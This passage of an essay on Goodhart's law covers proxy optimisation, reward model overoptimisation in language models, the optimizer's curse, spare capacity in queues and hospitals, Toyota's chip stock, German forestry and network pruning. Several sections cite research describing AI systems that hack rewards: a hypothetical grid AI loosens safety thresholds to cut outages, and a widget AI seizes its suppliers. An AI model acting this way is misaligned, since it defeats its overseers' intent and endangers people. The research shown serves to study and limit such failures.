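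Cross and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 identifies when this can happen, provided that the set of possible states is bounded. Consider the states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the lowest true value among these states is *η*, then enough optimisation of some proxy that mentions every attribute will push true value to *η*. They are clear that the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, not how likely a person or a training process is to choose it.

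Suppose the health authority adds home visits and support for carers to the clinic's target, but gives each only a tenth of the weight of a consultation or a vaccination. The best result for this target is about 7.04 each for consultations and vaccinations and 0.70 each for home visits and support for carers, so the two added services only just stay open. The true value is 15.5, which is still lower than at the start.

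### When leaving a good out does little harm

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on every good using resources that could otherwise be used to raise the proxy. Suppose a charity pays for the clinic's garden, and volunteers look after it on a plot the clinic could not use for anything else. Closing the garden would free no resources for consultations, so the manager would gain nothing by it. But the target gives the manager no reason to protect the garden either. If the clinic later wants the plot for a car park, the garden will be competing for land and will no longer be safe.

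A good left out of the objective can compete with it even when preserving that good costs no money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but greatly increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Keeping the thresholds tight cost nothing, but every protective shutdown counted against the target.

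Some omitted goods are worth less than what the same resources could produce elsewhere. Neth gives a case in which two goods can add up to at most 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y* alone. Putting everything into *y* maximises the proxy. It also maximises the true value, because a unit of *y* uses as much of the total as a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much. The director's magazine subscriptions may be like this. Someone enjoys them, so they are not waste in the strict sense, but the money may do more good elsewhere.

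A good may also survive because it helps to produce something the target does measure. The model leaves this out, since more of one good can never make another cheaper. But suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a week, each hour of treatment covers one patient, and each hour of training raises the number of patients treated per hour by 2 per cent. With *t* hours of training, the number treated is

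(100 − *t*)(1 + *t*/50)

If the manager cut all the training, the clinic would treat 100 patients. With 25 hours of training, it would treat 112.5, the maximum. A manager whose target counts only patients would therefore still have reason to spend a quarter of the clinic's hours on training.

However, the target protects only 25 hours of training. If the staff also use their training to help patients at other clinics, and each hour is worth half a patient there, the best amount for everyone is 37.5 hours, but the manager still chooses 25. The manager provides a good that serves the target only up to the amount the target requires, and only if they can see the connection. Training that takes three years to improve results doesn't help the manager meet a target that the authority checks every quarter.

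Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the optimiser cares only about the proxy. Many people working towards a target still care about what it leaves out. *Reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its reward function in a way that defeats its purpose, can also be weaker when the system still values what is left out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that gives each unevaluated quality a fraction, 1 − *λ*, of its true weight. Its Proposition 1 states that such qualities never get more effort than they should, and get strictly less whenever both the agent's choice and the best choice put some effort into everything. The result therefore predicts that these qualities are neglected, but not necessarily driven to their minimum. It is a special case of earlier work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on workers with several tasks.

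If the clinic's staff give the unmeasured services half their true weight and the measured ones full weight, they settle at about 6.3 for each measured service and 3.2 for each unmeasured one. The true value is then 19.0, close to the best possible and well above the starting 16. With these numbers, any weight above a seventh of the true weight leaves the clinic better off than it was. A little professional conscience can therefore prevent most of the damage, which may help explain why incomplete targets often do less harm in practice than the theorems suggest. Replacing conscientious staff with a system that follows the target exactly could also make a familiar target much more harmful.

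Optimisation may also stop before it reaches the bad states. Theorem 1 describes where the process ends, but not how long it takes. When the clinic reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), the manager has achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gain on the proxy, and true value has only just fallen back to its starting level. Stopping anywhere before then leaves the clinic better off than at the start. The best stopping point is (5, 5, 5, 5), after about two-thirds of the possible gain on the proxy.

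Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for AI systems with fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces a catastrophe unless its designers can supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But their Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' Law", shows that even a small amount of information can be useful if the system optimises gently enough. Some proxy, optimised at some positive level of pressure, then does better than the best default behaviour chosen without any information. The theorem requires that some defaults that look equally promising turn out better than others. Designers cannot learn from it which proxy to use or when to stop.

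Setting a modest target looks like a simple way to stop early. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post that examines Russell's remark, considers an AI system that makes widgets. An order to make as many as possible favours taking over the world and turning everything in it to widget production. An order to make 15 appears to favour an efficient factory and nothing more extreme. But suppose production, *v*, varies at random and the system's score is −(*v* − 15)². Its expected score is then

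−var(*v*) − (E(*v*) − 15)²

where var(*v*) is the variance, a measure of how much production fluctuates, and E(*v*) is average production. An efficient factory can make the second term zero. The system can still improve its score by reducing the fluctuations, perhaps by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The post concludes that modest targets can be dangerous too.

The equation also limits how much the system can gain this way. Variance cannot fall below zero, so if it is 4 in an ordinary factory, control can add at most 4 to the score. Even a moderate penalty for effort or disruption may make taking over the suppliers not worthwhile, but if the objective includes no such penalty, the system has reason to do it for a tiny gain.

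The smooth rise and fall of true value in the clinic also depends on the manager wasting nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an optimiser could make a huge cut to an omitted good for a tiny gain on the proxy. If the manager had ended home visits and support for carers in the first week and added one consultation, the proxy would have risen, but true value would have fallen from the start, and there would have been no good moment to stop.

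Even with a careful manager, someone has to notice when true value begins to fall. Neth observes that this may be difficult if the important goods are hard to measure or the damage takes time to appear. The clinic's proxy rises from 8 to 10 while true value rises, and from 10 to 12 while true value falls, so the monthly figures would look equally good before and after true value peaks.

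## Why a proxy gets worse as the search gets stronger

The clinic's manager helped patients by pursuing the target moderately, then harmed them by pursuing it further. This can happen for reasons other than the measure omitting something valuable. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal, and a campaign against waste can produce all of them.

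*Regressional* failure comes from random error, so it affects any inexact measure. Suppose analysts estimate how much an organisation would save by cutting each of its programmes, and managers cut the ones with the highest estimates. Some of these programmes rank high because they are wasteful, and others because the analysts happened to overestimate the savings.

*Extremal* failure happens when the search reaches conditions unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. A council might find that offices with ten staff per supervisor do as well as offices with five, and cost less. If it then cuts supervisors until each has sixty staff, its evidence no longer applies.

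In *causal* failure, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a good indicator. Well-run departments may spend little on urgent deliveries because they plan ahead. Banning urgent deliveries makes every department look well run by this measure, but doesn't improve anyone's planning.

*Adversarial* failure requires other people with goals of their own. Department heads who expect a 10 per cent cut can add 10 per cent to their budget requests and then give it up. The organisation records a saving but spends about as much as it would have without the cut.

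### When selecting harder still helps

Random error alone often does little harm. Write the measured score as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. Suppose the two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero and equal variance. The expected goal for an option that scores *m* is then *m*/2. On average, half of a high score is real and half is luck.

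If both terms have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The winner from the longer list falls further short of its score, but searching that list was still the right decision because the winner's true value is higher on average.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "benign" for cases like this. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and goal approaches zero, because their scores are close together and the small differences are mostly luck. But the average value of the goal among those selected keeps rising as the score threshold rises.

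Earlier work had assumed that the error was independent of the goal. This 2025 paper drops the assumption. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, the real share of a high score is

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, the share is one half. The paper shows that the outcome stays benign for normal distributions whatever the covariance, if the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, the share can be negative. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −1/4, so each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less of the goal. Estimates of savings could behave like this if analysts overestimated savings most for the programmes that would be most harmful to cut.

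### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, but in a *heavy-tailed* distribution their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

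*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how the distribution of a proxy's error affects selection. In one of its models, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, the average goal rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off, which is the weak form of the law. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average goal rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for an option picked at random. Extreme selection in this model therefore loses all the gains of moderate selection, but does no worse than random choice.

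The fall comes from a property of power laws. Suppose the probability density of the error falls with the fourth power of the error. Errors above *x* then average 1.5*x*. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score at least 10, so if it reaches that threshold, its score averages 15. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9, so if it reaches the threshold, its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and raising the threshold favours them.

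The opposite happens if the goal has the heavier tail. If a few programmes waste far more than all the others and the errors in the estimates are modest, the top of the list is its most reliable part.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be when the error has a heavy tail. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the limit is about the top half. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is not general, since in another of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

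El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The system chose among 100,000 possible settings using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content would be. This measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the setting with the highest measured score gave a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat so simple a model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that optimising a highly correlated measure can still produce a poor result.

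Heavy-tailed errors can do more harm when they depend on the goal, so it also matters which options have the large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example where large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls to its minimum, so strict selection is worse than picking at random. The goal falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter: doubling a high threshold divides the average goal by four with one tail and by eight with a lighter one.

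### Why a penalty for change can fail

AI developers try to limit this damage by keeping a system close to its original behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's *policy*, the probabilities of its different responses, so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

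Developers commonly subtract a penalty based on *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the new policy, *P*, has moved from the original, *Q*:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The sum is over all possible responses *x*. It is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives responses that the original would almost never have given. The hope is that the reward model makes only small errors on responses like the ones it learned from.

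*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty cannot guarantee this when errors make the rewards heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly like the original while very occasionally giving a response with an enormous score. Suppose the original policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so once in a hundred responses raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

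A policy can achieve any average reward with almost no penalty by making the high scores rarer and more extreme. If those scores are errors, the true value hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are ones the original model would have given. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but do not claim that training will usually find them. A reward with an upper limit would rule them out.

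Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if the errors and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit.

It also matters whether the errors are independent of true value, as a counterexample shows. Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An assessor measures values outside the range −1 to 1 exactly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre options inside it. An option that scores 8 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large positive error, because errors that large are far more common than true values of 8. The average true value of the selected options never exceeds 1, however high the selection threshold, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value.

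### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

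A walker in a walled field illustrates this in two dimensions. True reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east, so walking north-east increases both. The walker then reaches a wall that runs east-south-east and follows it. Moving east raises the proxy by more than moving slightly south lowers it, so the proxy keeps rising, but the southward movement reduces true reward. Before the wall, each metre added 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. Along the wall, each metre adds 0.38 to the proxy and takes 0.38 from the true reward.

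The walker could have used the slower gain on the proxy as a warning. Let *θ* be the largest angle that might separate the true direction from the proxy direction, and let *φ* be the angle between the path and the proxy direction. In the worst case, the true direction is at an angle of *φ* + *θ* to the path. True reward falls if this is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos *φ* < sin *θ*. Since cos *φ* is the proxy's rate of gain as a fraction of the fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop when

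proxy gain per unit of distance < sin *θ* × fastest possible rate

In the field, *θ* is 45 degrees and the fastest rate is 1, so the threshold is 0.71. The walker stops at the wall, where the rate drops to 0.38. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so a walker who stops there misses no safe stretch further on.

The tests used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle *θ* would fall, even if most would still rise.

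Karwowski and colleagues show how to calculate a safe stopping point, but the calculation requires knowing roughly how wrong the proxy is. If that estimate, *θ*, is too small, the rule fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, and that its optimisation therefore needs a limit.

### Experiments with reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens in language models. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the true objective. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preferences between pairs of responses,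 and optimised a language model against each proxy.

They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted the gold reward, *R*:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

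reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* determines the early gain and *β* determines how quickly it erodes. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More training data also generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy, although this may depend on the training settings.

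Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal failure. If the proxy's only fault had been independent normal noise, the gold reward would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they think the fall happens because the proxy's errors depend on the true value. Neither explanation covers a mismatch between the gold model and people, which Gao's experiment could not detect.

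Later studies found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. The problem therefore persists without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far the amount of data allows optimisation to go. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

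√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is now the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* reaches about log *M*, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks harm. The returns to data are also small. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The square-root formula fitted the peak rewards closely, with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990.

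Fresh feedback helps too, but each additional round helps less. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* log *k* to the final reward, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings less benefit each time.

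A more accurate proxy can give worse results under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points against 60 on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins and losses.

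The gold model was a verdict-only judge, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges that did well. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the stories in a small follow-up. It chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question. Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

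One of the highly rated writers began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. The judges compared two stories at a time, so their ratings left out the value of variety across the whole collection.

### A list sorted by estimated savings

A savings drive usually starts with a list of possible cuts, sorted by how much each would save. Even if the estimates are right on average, the ones at the top will tend to be too high, because overestimating an item's savings moves it up the list. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, quoted in *Optimizer’s curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

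The overestimate grows as the list of possible cuts gets longer. Suppose none of an organisation's possible cuts would save anything overall, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £10,000. On average, the top item will appear to save about £15,000 on a list of 10 and about £32,000 on a list of 1,000. A team that searches harder will therefore report a bigger saving even when there is no saving to find.

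Sorting cuts by estimated saving also favours the ones that people understand least. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example that also applies to cuts. Five cuts would each save £10,000, and their estimates have a standard deviation of £2,000. Five others would each lose £20,000, but their estimates have a standard deviation of £100,000. One of the harmful cuts will be at the top of the list about nine times in ten. Cutting unused software licences with good records is like the first group, and cutting a research programme whose benefits nobody can value is like the second. A misplaced decimal point or an inflated contract value can also put an item at the top.

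The standard remedy is to reduce each estimate according to how uncertain it is. Suppose that true savings across all the items average zero, with a standard deviation of £10,000. An analyst should then multiply each estimate by

Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*))

This fraction is about 0.96 for the well-understood cuts, so an estimate of £12,000 becomes about £11,500. For the poorly understood ones it is about 0.01, so an estimate of £150,000 becomes about £1,500, and the order of the list reverses. Smith and Winkler proposed a correction of this kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers relied on hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the whole set of estimates to determine how much to adjust each one.

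The correction works only if the analyst knows how large the errors are. Arbital points out that a wide search will also pick out any items whose uncertainty the analyst has underestimated. The correction also cannot restore a cost that the estimate never included. If the office were almost certain that cutting the spare server would save £2,000 a year, the formula would barely change that figure, and the estimate would still omit the expected loss of £5,000.

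## Spare capacity and hidden support that ordinary measures miss

The spare server in the director's office looked idle because nothing had gone wrong yet. The boiler needed its inspection, but the inspection looked unnecessary because a boiler that misses one will usually keep the office warm for the rest of the winter.

The spare server is *slack*, which is capacity, stock or time that is idle in normal conditions and available when conditions change. The inspection is *support*, which is work that the measured output depends on after a delay. A manager who cuts slack loses nothing until something goes wrong. Cutting support eventually reduces output even if nothing unusual happens, but by then the manager may have moved to another job.

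### How waits grow as idle time disappears

Some slack is useful every day. Suppose one clerk serves customers who arrive at random, and the clerk is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, called the *utilisation*. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait, measured in service times, is

*u* / (1 − *u*)

If the average wait is *w* service times, a customer spends an average of *w* + 1 service times in the office, including their own turn at the counter. On average *u* customers arrive per service time, so the office contains *u*(*w* + 1) people on average. A new customer has that many people ahead, and the model assumes that each of them, even the one already at the counter, needs one more service time on average. So *w* = *u*(*w* + 1), which rearranges to the formula.

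| Clerk busy | Average wait in service times | Wait if each customer takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 95 minutes |

When the clerk is busy 80 per cent of the time, anyone looking for waste would notice the 12 idle minutes in every hour. If the manager closes a neighbouring counter and the clerk becomes busy 95 per cent of the time, customers served per paid hour rise by 19 per cent, but the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 95.

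Customers wait because arrivals and service times are irregular. If customers arrived exactly five minutes apart and each took exactly five minutes, the clerk could work without a break and nobody would queue. Even with random arrivals, making every service the same length would halve the wait. An organisation can therefore need less slack if it first makes its work more regular, but an order to cut idle time does not require that step.

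### How full a hospital can be

Hospitals face the same problem with beds, and many aim to keep average occupancy below 85 per cent. According to *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers*, nobody knows where that figure came from, and people often justify it by misusing a simulation by Bagust and colleagues. In that simulation of 200 medical beds, immediate access began to fail at 80 to 85 per cent occupancy, and bed crises appeared at around 90 per cent.

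The same source checked these results with the Erlang B equation, which gives the share of arrivals turned away when every place is full. A hospital with 200 beds would turn away about 0.1 per cent of patients at 83 per cent occupancy, 1 per cent at 90 and 3 per cent at 93. The share also depends heavily on size, so an auditor cannot use a single occupancy percentage to decide which beds are surplus. By the same equation, a separate 20-bed ward would turn away 1 per cent at about 60 per cent occupancy, because a few extra patients can fill it.

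Official targets for hospital bed occupancy allow for some spare capacity. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* reports that Sweden's guidelines set 85 per cent for unplanned care and 95 per cent for planned care. The planned-care target is higher because a hospital can schedule an operation for a day when it has a bed. The same study cites evidence that deaths begin to rise when occupancy exceeds 92.5 per cent, but notes that the best rate is disputed. Occupancy doesn't measure how ill the patients are or how much nursing they need.

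Bed occupancy in English hospitals averaged 90.6 per cent in 2019. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* describes repeated findings that fuller hospitals have more infections, other adverse events and deaths, especially above 90 per cent occupancy. Researchers have not run prospective controlled studies, so some of the association may arise because sicker patients fill beds and die more often.

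One kind of idle capacity cannot always replace another. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* counted 11,851 hospital-days (one hospital open for one day) during the first wave of COVID-19. All the general beds, including extra beds for the surge, were full on only 10 of those hospital-days, but every bed that could take a mechanical ventilator was full on 226. The empty general beds would have looked like a waste of money, and they would not have helped a patient who needed a ventilator.

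Hospitals may also admit fewer people from the emergency department when they are fuller, and waiting times may not show this. *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) found this pattern at Helsingborg General Hospital in Sweden. Doctors there may have sent home people who needed a bed, or they may have become stricter about admitting people who didn't. A later study, *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department is not universally associated with hospital bed occupancy*, found that the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

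### Toyota's exception for chips

Toyota became famous for holding as little stock as possible, and Ohno counted inventory as waste. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Toyota's own plants suffered limited damage, but the company stopped assembling cars throughout Japan because it could not get parts. Its staff first had to find out who their suppliers' suppliers were, and *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) describes them sticking the details on the walls on Post-it notes. They eventually identified 659 damaged supplier sites, according to *地震再次逼停丰田* (汽车商业评论, 2026), a Chinese trade-press history of Japanese carmakers and earthquakes.

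Toyota then made an exception to its low-stock rule. It listed 500 priority items and required suppliers to hold two to six months of chips, depending on each chip's delivery time. Four unnamed people gave Shirouzu these figures in interviews for *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*. Toyota's finance chief, Kenta Kon, gave a lower range in February 2021, "one to four months of stocks as necessary", as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Toyota pays for the stock by returning part of the annual price cuts it demands from suppliers.

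The stock helped when a worldwide chip shortage began to stop car factories in early 2021. Barrett reports that General Motors cut production by 278,000 vehicles through May and that Ford had to halve its output in the second quarter. Toyota stayed largely on target until May and put its loss from chip-related closures in Japan at 20,000 vehicles, less than 1 per cent of a year's production there.

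Then in August Toyota announced that it would make 360,000 fewer vehicles than planned in September, a cut of about 40 per cent. Bloomberg's *Toyota's global output plunges on Southeast Asia supply-chain issues* (2021) reported that it made 512,765, down from 841,915 a year earlier. 汽车商业评论 attributes the cuts to a chip shortage that outlasted Toyota's stock of chips. But a Toyota spokesperson quoted at the time in IndustryWeek's *Toyota Announces 40% Worldwide Production Cut Due Next Month* said that COVID-19 outbreaks among suppliers in Southeast Asia were a bigger problem than the chip shortage.

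How long a stock lasts depends on how far deliveries fall. If they drop by a fraction *f*, a stock of *s* months lasts *s*/*f* months. Four months of chips covers a one-third shortfall for a year, but a complete stoppage for only four months. A chip stock also cannot replace other missing parts.

Toyota's better start in 2021 may have had other causes too. It had alternative suppliers, had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, and had built a supply-chain database called RESCUE. Toyota says the database cut the time to locate a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. A comparison with Ford can't separate the effect of the stock from these advantages.

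In 2026 Toyota still makes an exception for chips, and 汽车商业评论 describes low stock as the rule for most other parts. Toyota's *Sustainability Data Book* (2026) commits the company to keep reviewing its continuity plan, but that part of the book does not give a number of months for chips. Toyota now also shares RESCUE with other companies through the Japanese carmakers' association.

Two recent shocks have tested different parts of this policy. When the chipmaker Nexperia's exports stopped in autumn 2025, the Toyota supplier Denso had ample stock and, according to Chiang and Hsiao, could replace 99 per cent of the Nexperia chips it used with general-purpose ones from other firms. The memory-chip shortage of 2026 has lasted longer because chipmakers prefer to sell to AI data centres. By November, Denso was turning to long-term contracts to secure supplies, and Chiang reported in *Denso sees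 profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through* (2026) that higher component costs had reduced its profits.

In July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto, and Toyota suspended three plants in Fukuoka, to the north. It also had to idle a plant in Aichi, more than 600 kilometres from the damage, as Reuters' *Japan quake snarls auto and chip supply chains as toll hits 34* reported. Toyota found no widespread structural damage at the Fukuoka plants, but engineers still had to check whether the shaking had put precision machines out of adjustment, and a stockpile of chips could not have made those checks faster.

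### What German foresters cleared away

The standard example of lost support is German scientific forestry, which the political scientist James C. Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so foresters developed ways to estimate how much saleable wood a forest held and how much they could cut each year. They counted timber and firewood in their tables but left out the leaves that villagers fed to animals, bark, fruit, mushrooms, game, undergrowth and dead wood.

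Over the following decades, foresters replaced many mixed woods with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all planted at the same time. They cleared the undergrowth, which made the trees easier to count and fell. The villagers immediately lost grazing, fodder and medicines. The first generation of trees did very well.

A generation of spruce takes about 80 years to grow, so problems with the wood took roughly a century to become clear. Scott quotes the German forestry professor Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that yields from pure spruce commonly fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations. On Scott's account, the first spruces had lived partly on soil built up by the old mixed forest. The new forest put less back into the soil and was more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and reintroduced ants and spiders to try to restore what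 they had removed.

Such a mistake can look like a success for generations. Suppose a mixed forest yields 100 units of wood per generation. Clearing it raises the first yield to 110, but each later yield is 15 per cent lower than the one before, so the next two are 93.5 and 79.5. After two generations, or 160 years, the cleared forest is still ahead, with a total of 203.5 units against 200. After three, it is behind, with 283 against 300.

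An accurate forecast might not have stopped the clearing either. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, £1 of wood in 80 years is worth about 9 pence today, so a forester who discounted future income at that rate would still clear. Whether this is an error depends on how much the owner cares about people who will need the forest in 80 years.

Forestry research supports a narrower claim about yields than the one Scott took from Plochmann. The forester Julian Evans reviewed the evidence in *Sustainability of Forest Plantations* (1999). The best-known early report, by Eilhard Wiedemann in 1923, found that about 8 per cent of second- and third-generation spruce stands in Saxony had fallen by two quality classes. Evans attributes this mainly to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Young spruce there now grows faster than it did 50 or 100 years ago.

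In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) found a similar change in long-running experimental plots. Spruce stands were adding about 10 per cent more volume than in 1960, which the researchers linked mainly to higher temperatures and longer growing seasons. Faster growth from these causes could hide some soil damage, but it rules out the simple claim that every later generation yields less.

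Centuries of grazing, cutting and raking up leaves had also left many soils in the old woods poor, and conifers were among the few trees that would grow well on them. Leaf gathering, one of the uses missing from the foresters' tables, took nutrients from the soil, so stopping it helped the trees. Not all German foresters favoured single-species planting. Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forest in 1886.

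The evidence for vulnerability is stronger. After the drought of 2018–2020, Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) used satellite images to estimate that Germany had lost about 500,000 hectares of tree cover, roughly 5 per cent of its forest, with conifers worst affected. Variety in a forest therefore seems to work partly as slack. It may add little wood in a good decade, but it makes one drought or one species of beetle less likely to kill most of the trees.

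### Pruning a neural network

Engineers who shrink AI models face a similar difficulty. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights, and *pruning* removes those that seem to contribute least, commonly the ones closest to zero. When the engineers then test the smaller network, its average accuracy has often hardly changed, so the removed weights look like waste in the strict sense.

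Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined which images pruned networks got wrong. They trained groups of networks at different levels of pruning and compared each group's most common answer for every image, which reduced the chance of mistaking one network's quirks for an effect of pruning. Overall accuracy was similar even between networks with radically different numbers of weights, but answers changed on a narrow subset of images, and accuracy fell much more in some classes than in others. The affected images tended to be unusual or difficult, and people also found some of them hard to label.

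An average can easily hide this. Suppose a test has 10,000 images, 50 of them of a rare kind. If pruning reduces the number of rare images the network gets right from 40 to 20, its accuracy on them halves, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. An engineer might well accept that loss to halve the cost of running the network, but someone who depends on the rare cases, such as a doctor looking for an uncommon disease, would not.

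Language models show a related pattern. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Some versions had fewer weights, and others stored each weight less precisely (*quantisation*). Reducing the number of weights harmed the models' memory for facts more than their reasoning, so a test made up only of logic puzzles would understate the damage.

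The study also found that current quantisation methods compress a few parts of the network too much. Protecting 2 per cent of the weights raised average accuracy by 6.57 per cent. Once the researchers had located the important weights, they could therefore protect them and still keep most of the saving.

### When slack hides waste
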